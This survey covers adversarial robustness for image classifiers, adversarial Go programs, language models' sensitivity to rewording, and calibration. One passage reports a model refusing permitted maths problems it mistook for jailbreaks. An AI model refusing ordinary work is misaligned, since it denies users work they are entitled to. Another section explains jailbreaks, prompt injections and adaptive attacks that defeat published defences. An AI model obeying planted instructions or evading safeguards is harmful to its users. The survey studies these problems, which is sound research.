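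If a defence rounds its input, an attacker who knows this can still find adversarial examples by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. If the defence resizes images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random resizings. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences from a single conference relied on obscuring the gradient. Their adaptive attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

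Writing a good adaptive attack takes time and skill, and two researchers may write attacks of very different strength. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed alternative that runs four attacks on each image. Two follow the gradient and adjust their step sizes automatically, one searches for the nearest image that the network classifies differently, and one tries random square patches without using gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

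RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In late 2020 it listed four published defences with robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, compared with 0% for an undefended network. The four defences had ordinary accuracy of about 89% to 94%.

Testing a defence with several attacks matters because a network can resist one and fail completely against another. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with Robey's method, which concentrates on the most damaging of many random perturbations. The network classified 33.45% of images correctly after a 20-step gradient attack, but none after a 20-step attack that used a different loss.

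Developers can also tune their defences to a fixed test. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results look too good.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested how much AutoAttack misses. They plotted each network's robust accuracy against the size of the permitted perturbation and measured how far a large pool of attacks lowered the curve. Across 30 defended networks, AutoAttack achieved at least 98.29% of that reduction for the max norm and at least 93.67% for the $L_2$ norm. The usual max-norm scores are therefore close to the lowest that known attacks can produce, though a better attack may still appear.

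Scionis and colleagues also object that RobustBench ranks defences at a single perturbation limit. When they varied the limit, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking under the max norm, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five under $L_2$.

### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44%, for Madry and colleagues' network, to 71%, for one by Peng and colleagues in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues' network then reached 73.71%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised this to 75.28% by modifying that network after training.

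*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, has the best 2025 result here. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The transformer scored slightly lower under attack than Amini and colleagues' network but about two points higher on unaltered images.

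| Network | Year | Accuracy on intact images (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack, limit 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| RobustBench leader | late 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Amini and colleagues | 2024 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

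On ImageNet, where the usual limit is only 4/255, Amini and colleagues raised the record from 59.56% to 62.12%. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that their networks still led both RobustBench rankings in July 2026 and that no entry was newer than 2024. Progress was fast until about 2020 and has been slow since.

The latest gains on the leaderboard warrant some caution. Amini and colleagues insert a filter before each of the network's activation functions. Whenever an internal value is close to its average over the training images, the filter replaces it with that average. This leaves an attacker less room for small changes, but it also makes the gradient zero near the average, much as rounding does. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which gives some protection against a misleading result, so the improvement may well be real. But it is only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10,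 and it would be more convincing if it survived an attack that computed gradients as if the filter weren't there.

Much of the earlier progress came from training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers began to add artificial ones from image generators. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and artificial images. When trained only on real images, it correctly classified 77.2% of intact images and 56.9% of images under a 40-step gradient attack. When 90% of the training images were artificial, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

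### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

More computing power has brought large improvements elsewhere in deep learning, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that it does little for robustness. They trained 320 networks with different sizes, losses, data and numbers of attack steps, took the best result at each level of compute, and fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

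Under this formula, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which takes a network from 60% to 61.4%, while the electricity bill rises almost ninefold. These runs used at most a million artificial images, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the data grow along with the network.

Bartoldson and colleagues varied both. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. For images of a given quality, one of their formulas for the loss under attack is

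$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but $E$ remains however large both become. Poorer images raise $B$ and $E$.

The formula implied that the previous record-holder was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, gave it more images, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record network reached 73.71%, using 300 million different artificial images and over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

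The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images as good as CIFAR-10's own. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. Running that many would take 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

The estimate of $10^{30}$ extends the curve to hundreds of millions of times the compute of the record run, so it could be wrong by a lot. It also assumes no improvement in network design or training methods. A version of Wu and colleagues' transformer with about a third as many weights as the earlier convolutional record-holder did slightly better after 2,000 passes through the training data (71.31% against 70.69%), which suggests that design matters. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better algorithms and designs,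 because scaling up the existing ones is impractical.

### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

The ceiling could come from the formula itself, which includes a constant $E$ that scaling can't remove. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for another explanation in the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked images and then the originals, and GPT-4 classified the attacked ones.

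People got only about 64% of the attacked images right. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 test images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of roughly 10% for attacked images that no longer fit their labels comes from the average human error rate. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. An attacked image of a horse, for instance, might now look like another animal. The remaining invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

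In these images the right answer has changed or disappeared, so a network that still answers "horse" is marked correct even though people would disagree. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the test. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, leaving a gap of 17 points. The invalid images make 100% the wrong target, but they account for only about a quarter of the network's errors.

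The study was small, with only three participants, all from the research team, and it didn't check its assumption that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. The invalid images are also specific to the network under attack. An ordinary network fails on almost every image after changes that people barely notice, so bad labels can't explain its score of 0%.

### Proofs instead of attacks

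A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the network's answer. One such defence, randomised smoothing, works with large networks. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the answer the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved an exact guarantee for this method in 2019.

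Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives the top answer for a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability that it gives the runner-up. No change with an $L_2$ size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two similar images. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the top answer's probability is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and the runner-up's is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$, whatever the network computes. The radius $R$ is the distance at which these two bounds meet.

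For example, if $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is $0.25\times4.652$, or about 1.16, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.326. If the attacker moves the image by 1.0, the top answer still has a probability of at least 63% and the runner-up at most 37%.

This guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but it has several costs:

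- The developer has to estimate the probabilities by running the network many times. If 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 10,000 copies that all agree, the radius is 1.60.
- Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, so it destroys detail and lowers accuracy. Halving the noise also halves the radius if the probabilities stay the same.
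- The radius is an $L_2$ distance, which an attacker can use up by changing every number slightly. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 guarantees safety only against max-norm changes of about 5/255. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it covers less than one brightness level.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 62.12% that ImageNet networks score under AutoAttack, because the two use different norms and only the certified figure comes with a proof. The proof establishes only that the smoothed network's prediction stays the same within the radius, so the same formula can certify a wrong prediction, such as labelling a cat as a dog.

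### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images. This makes sense if, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, fragile patterns contain real information about the class. Papers on defences rarely report how much accuracy is lost, so Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. The table gives averages in percentage points, except in the last column, which shows the most robust network's accuracy on unaltered images, followed by its accuracy on attacked ones.

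| Test and perturbation limit | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of the same design | Most robust network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.9 | 93.6 / 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | −7.7 | −4.0 | 95.5 / 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | −29.5 | −14.0 | 75.1 / 44.8 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | 78.8 / 62.1 |

The third column is the fairer comparison, because the best ordinary networks also benefit from better designs and sometimes far more data. It includes only exact matches of design. Where no exact match exists, Bunzel reports gaps based on a similar design, but some of these look wrong. For example, the figure for the CIFAR-100 leader implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the similar design's accuracy on the much easier CIFAR-10.

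For a user choosing between the best available networks, though, the first comparison may be more relevant. Out of 1,000 unattacked ImageNet photographs, the most robust network misclassifies about 212 and the best ordinary one about 90. A company that doesn't expect attacks would have little reason to accept the extra errors.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who argue that it is inherent, and later work that claims to reconcile accuracy and robustness. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the loss comes from a shortage of data, since adding artificial images improved accuracy on both intact and attacked images. They also experimented with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the network's outputs for an intact image and its attacked copy differ.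 Raising the weight of this penalty from 2 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%. Past a certain point, then, increasing the penalty can reduce ordinary accuracy without making the network more robust.

### Measuring likely failures instead of the worst one

Like Robey, Zhang and colleagues look at typical alterations instead of only the worst one. Their benchmark uses probabilistic robustness, the chance that the network's answer stays correct after a random perturbation:

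$$\text{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

On CIFAR-10, an undefended network kept 97.64% of its correct answers when random noise changed each pixel value by up to 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255. Under AutoAttack with a similar limit, it kept none. Adversarial training raised the share kept under random noise to 99.63% and accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 46.34%. From results like these across 229 networks, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need to train specifically against random noise, because adversarial training protects against it "for free".

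But their measure counts only images that the network got right before the noise was added, and adversarial training reduces the number of those. Multiplying this measure by ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both before and after the noise. These shares are in the middle columns below.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Intact images (%) | Noise up to 0.03 (%) | Noise up to 0.08 (%) | Noise up to 0.12 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
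|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 46.3 |

The adversarially trained network performs worst of the three under mild noise and best only when the noise is heavy. A hospital whose scanner adds a little grain to its images would therefore do better with a network trained with random noise, provided that nobody is trying to fool the system.

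### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Real opponents don't have to respect limits such as 8/255, which are mathematically convenient. In the board game Go, an opponent may play any legal move. Every resulting position is a real one with a real winner, so the problem of invalid labels doesn't arise.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The new program won nearly all its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to lead KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. A strong amateur also learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without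 a computer's help.

Researchers then tried three defences: training the program on positions containing such rings, training it through repeated rounds against new opponents, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences worked well against known opponents, but fresh opponents trained against the defended programs still won most of their games.

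## Language models under reworded and hostile input

A limit such as 8/255 makes sense for pixels because changes that small don't alter what an image shows. Text has no comparable unit. Changing one word can preserve a question's meaning or reverse it, so researchers have to decide case by case which changes should not affect the model's answer.

Studies of language models under changed input examine two problems that are easy to confuse. One is sensitivity to harmless changes, such as typing a dash instead of a colon, reordering the options, asking about Maria instead of Oliver, or adding an irrelevant sentence. The other is failure on text written to mislead the model. As with images, a model that handles harmless changes well can still do badly on hostile ones.

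### Formatting, and how to mark the answers

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested whether the layout of a prompt (the text a model receives) affects accuracy. For 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they generated equivalent layouts by varying capitalization, spacing, option numbering, and the punctuation between a label such as "Passage" and its text. They drew ten layouts at random for each task and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest.

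The median performance gap between prompt layouts was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points for every version of Meta's LLaMA-2 tested, and the largest gap was 76 points. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points. Substantial gaps remained with larger models, with more solved examples in the prompt, and with instruction tuning. Changing the layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When one of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different layout.

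Scoring methods can exaggerate this sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues' main results come from comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the permitted answers, which may differ from what the model would write. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with a more flexible one, in which another language model judges whether a written answer means the same as the correct one. The study used seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. On one benchmark, the scores of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the flexible method, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

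The steadiness probably didn't come from a lenient judge accepting wrong answers. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, and on a mathematics benchmark, a program that checks whether two expressions are equal also found little variation. Still, Hua and colleagues used newer models than Sclar and colleagues, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the original 7.5 points came from the marking.

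Flexible marking also doesn't help when a program has to read the answer. Hospital software that expects a fixed format may reject a correct diagnosis written in a different format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks under different formatting instructions, and measured accuracy and how many answers a program could parse. Format sensitivity differed sharply between models.

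Size and training seem to reduce prompt sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that it falls as models in the same series get larger, and that instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their base models. Adding a single solved example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially. This is compatible with Sclar and colleagues' result, since an effect can shrink without disappearing. Some of the most dramatic figures still cited are old. For example, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

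### Average accuracy and accuracy on every wording

A standard deviation of 0.5 points may suggest that wording hardly matters, but it describes a model's total score, and individual answers can change a lot while the total stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in 12 wordings:

| Number of questions | Wordings answered correctly, out of 12 | Points towards average accuracy | Points towards accuracy on all 12 wordings |
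|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in total | – | 85 | 70 |

The average accuracy is 85%, but the model answers only 70% of the questions correctly in every wording. For another 20%, whether the user gets a correct answer depends on the wording. If the model's mistakes on that 20% are spread evenly across the wordings, it still scores exactly 85% under each one, so the standard deviation is zero.

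In symbols, let $c(q,r)$ be 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly in wording $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $Q$ questions and $R$ wordings, the two measures are

$$\frac{1}{QR}\sum_{q,r}c(q,r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{Q}\sum_q\min_r c(q,r).$$

The minimum here selects the worst case, as the maximum does in the worst-case loss for images, but it is taken over only a dozen ordinary wordings.

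Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern when human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 sampled questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. The figure was 88% for a test of short factual questions and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes between templates. Annotation errors might explain some of them. If annotators misjudged one answer in 100, about 11% of otherwise unanimous questions would appear to have mixed results.

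Average accuracy is the right measure for someone who will ask a question once, in ordinary words. The stricter measure matters more when several people rely on the same answer. For example, two doctors who describe the same patient in different words should get the same advice.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

School mathematics allows a stronger test, because researchers can change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates, made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new sets. Changing names had less effect than changing numbers. The researchers suspected that some of the original problems were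 in the training data, and hypothesised that the models copied familiar reasoning steps instead of reasoning logically.

They also noted that scores varied between the 50 sets, and that Gemma 2's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Chance could produce a gap of that size. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 16 points apart. The expected gap is smaller if some problems are much harder than others. The variation does show that success depends on the particular names and numbers, but the same would be true of a student who understands the method and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes.

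Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models showed a statistically significant effect. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and after adjusting for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. Długosz and colleagues conclude that only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns, and that the others had a mixture of weaknesses, including poor arithmetic.

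Their reanalysis undermines the sweeping claim about reasoning more than the evidence for the effect. If changing the problems made no difference, we would expect about one significant result in 20 by chance, not eight. A non-significant result also doesn't prove there was no drop, especially with only 100 original problems for comparison. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) altered GSM8K problems in a different way and found that every model it tested did worse on the altered versions, even when the number of calculation steps stayed the same.

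Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell most, by up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant detail to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat this test.

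In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four newer models (o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-mini) on the same 100 problems. She altered the problems in several ways, including rewording, typing errors, layout changes and irrelevant sentences, at up to five levels of severity. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences without collapsing, but GPT-4o-mini collapsed.

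This is an improvement on the kiwi results, but the threshold for collapse is generous. A model can fall from 95% to 77% without meeting it. The problems are also easy, and none of the four models was among the strongest by late 2026.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on harder problems. It scrambles the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. Most of these changes are much harsher than rewording. A person could undo the scrambling with pen and paper, and the prompt included instructions where they were needed. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. All the models did relatively well when only words were substituted. The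 open models did worst when the scrambling broke words into separate letters, perhaps because a model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached a length limit, so some of these failures may be unfinished solutions.

Leading models also seem to recover from mistakes in their input. When *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions containing errors, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 changed by no more than one percentage point.

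Harmless changes to short mathematical problems now lower the strongest models' accuracy only slightly on average. There is less evidence on how often a model answers every wording of the same problem correctly, which few of these studies report, and on how models handle rewording in tasks with no single correct answer.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Accuracy collapsed for all four models Golsefid tested when she added instructions that conflicted with the problem. The added lines left the numbers and the correct answer unchanged but told the model to do something else, sometimes claiming authority. Obeying such a line may not always be a mistake, because it arrives in the same message as the problem and the model has to infer which one the user means. But the result shows that models that ignore irrelevant details can still follow misleading instructions.

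Security researchers study more serious failures caused by hostile input. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's wishes.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that problems like these are harder to define, solve and measure than adversarial examples for images. They presented their paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, at the ICML machine-learning conference.

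They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, starting with what counts as success. An image classifier either names the right class or doesn't, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and a non-expert may be unable to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Limits on the attacker are also harder to justify. An image attack needs a limit so that the right answer stays the same, but a jailbreak doesn't, since the developer wants the model to withhold the harmful content whatever the input. Attackers may even retrain an open-weight model. Retraining wouldn't count as an attack on an image classifier, because anyone can train a classifier to give wrong answers, but a retrained language model may still contain the knowledge that its developer wanted it to withhold.

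These problems are harder to solve because they are hard to define. An attacker can follow a gradient through the continuous pixel values of an image, but text consists of separate tokens, and there is no agreed formula for harm that an attack could maximise. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. Developers therefore can't generate the strongest attacks automatically and train against them, as adversarial training does for images. Robustness also can't be proved for now, because a guarantee like the one randomised smoothing gives needs a stated limit on the attack.

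The success of attacks and defences is also hard to measure. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge makes mistakes, may be open to attack, and can overrate a defence that filters answers in much the same way as it does. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is useless. Companies also update their models without announcement, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

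Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions independently in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They also describe a way of checking tests of image defences that is lost with language models. Researchers can remove the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The attacker can then replace the whole image and should always win, so if the defence still appears to hold, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence works.

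The argument is strongest for jailbreaks and weaker for prompt injections. Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal in a prompt injection is often clear. If the aim is to make an assistant send an unauthorised email, anyone can check whether it sent one. The main difficulties there are finding the strongest attack and building a realistic test environment.

### Four replies

One of four objections that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has moved on to the right problem. On this view, researchers always knew that tiny pixel changes were a simplified stand-in for real attacks, so the new difficulty may just be that real security is hard. This could well be true, and it would explain why progress is hard to see, but it doesn't show that there is any. Rando and colleagues think that demonstrating a real vulnerability is worthwhile even when nobody can define the harm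 precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, and they point out that even the simplified image problem remains unsolved.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier must label every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to define what the model must never produce, let alone test for it. Some defences look inside the model for signs of unwanted behaviour. Similar detectors for adversarial images seemed promising until new attacks defeated them.

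A more practical view is that companies don't need a perfectly secure model if they surround it with enough other safeguards. Rando and colleagues grant that this approach has clearly protected users from harmful content, but object that the systems are becoming too complex and secret for outsiders to test rigorously. Their objection is a reason to give outsiders more access, but it doesn't show that the safeguards fail.

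Rando and colleagues accept the objection that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones. But they distinguish this progress against typical attacks from security against the worst one, which they think has barely improved. Most models, they write, can still produce harmful content under attack.

This last exchange makes the paper's subtitle look too strong. We can't infer that there has been no progress just because progress is hard to measure. The argument supports only the weaker claim that many published reports of progress are unreliable.

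### Falling success rates and the attacks that remain

How much a lower average failure rate helps depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose an older model gives in to 20% of attempts and a newer one to 0.5%, and that attempts are independent. The expected number of attempts before a success rises from 5 to 200. If the company blocks an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 89% on the older model to 5% on the newer one. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts on the newer model still has a 99% chance, almost as high as on the older model.

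Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and share what works. A single reliable method could raise a 0.5% success rate to nearly 100% for everyone who knows it. How much this matters depends on the harm. A shop can tolerate a chatbot that is occasionally rude, but one leak of dangerous instructions might cause serious damage.

A falling attack success rate is also weak evidence of robustness if the attacks tested are weak. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time even against undefended models, while researchers who combined human-designed attacks with automated search came close to 100%. A developer who trains a model to refuse a known collection of attacks can therefore report a large improvement on that collection without making new attacks much harder. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that most of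 12 published defences for language models failed against attacks adapted to them, as many image defences had before.

A safeguard can also lower the jailbreak rate by refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. In Golikov and colleagues' test, the accuracy of Claude 4.6 Opus fell by an average of 52%, mostly because it refused to solve scrambled mathematics problems. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambling as an attempted jailbreak, but did not confirm this. A model that refused every request would have a jailbreak rate of zero, so the rate means little unless the developer also reports how often the model refuses ordinary users.

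## Confident errors and invented facts

When a model's answer would otherwise be wrong, its best reply is "I don't know", although refusing a harmless mathematics problem is a fault. To reply this way at the right times, a model needs a measure of how likely its answer is to be right. For a classifier, an obvious measure is the probability it assigns to its top answer, and research on this problem began by checking whether those probabilities were accurate.

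### Calibration, and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. The usual summary for classifiers is the expected calibration error. Sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_b$:

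$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here is the calculation for an invented X-ray reader tested on 1,000 images:

| Average confidence (%) | X-rays | Read correctly | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Gap × share of X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 200 | 130 | 65 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 95 | 700 | 595 | 85 | 10 | 7.0 |

The expected calibration error is 9.5 points. Most of it comes from the last row, where a doctor who trusts the stated confidence would expect 35 errors but get 105.

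But a low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. This reader is right on 78.5% of all the X-rays. If it reported 78.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the doctor couldn't use that number to pick out the 215 mistakes.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern image classifiers were overconfident, much more so than small networks of the 1990s. The training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class, helps explain why. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising $p$, so its confidence keeps growing after its accuracy has stopped improving. One remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 4, the top answer gets a probability of 98.2%.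 Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88.1% without changing the answer.

Developers choose the constant in temperature scaling using held-out data, so it suits only data of that kind. When the data shifts, accuracy falls more than confidence does. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration worsened as test images became less like the training images, and that temperature scaling did little to prevent this.

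### Finding the errors of vision-language models

CLIP and similar models give each candidate phrase a probability based on how well it matches an image. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models are generally less overconfident than ordinary classifiers but can still give a high probability to a wrong answer, such as "Siberian husky" for an American Eskimo dog. Lafon and colleagues trained a small second network to predict such failures from the image and all the candidate phrases, and report that it consistently predicts them better than the model's own probability does.

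In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) estimated CLIP's uncertainty without training a second network. They recorded CLIP's internal features for labelled images and fitted a normal distribution to the features of each class. Their detector checks how typical a new image is of the class CLIP has chosen, then averages the result with CLIP's own confidence. Ten labelled images per class were enough to beat earlier methods.

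Suppose we reject CLIP's answers when their confidence falls below a threshold, set so that we keep 95% of the correct ones. If we use CLIP's own confidence, 71% of its errors on ImageNet also pass. Lin and colleagues' detector reduces this to 55%. On satellite photographs, it reduces the share from 88% to 16%.

The improvement shrinks under distribution shift. A detector that learns what typical images look like is least reliable on unusual ones, where people need it most. With a different version of CLIP and a detector built from ordinary ImageNet photographs, the share of errors that went undetected fell from 71% to 59% on ImageNetV2, but only from 68% to 65% on digitally damaged images. On ImageNet-A, the hand-picked failures, the detector ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 76% for CLIP's own confidence.

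### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and all of them were wrong.

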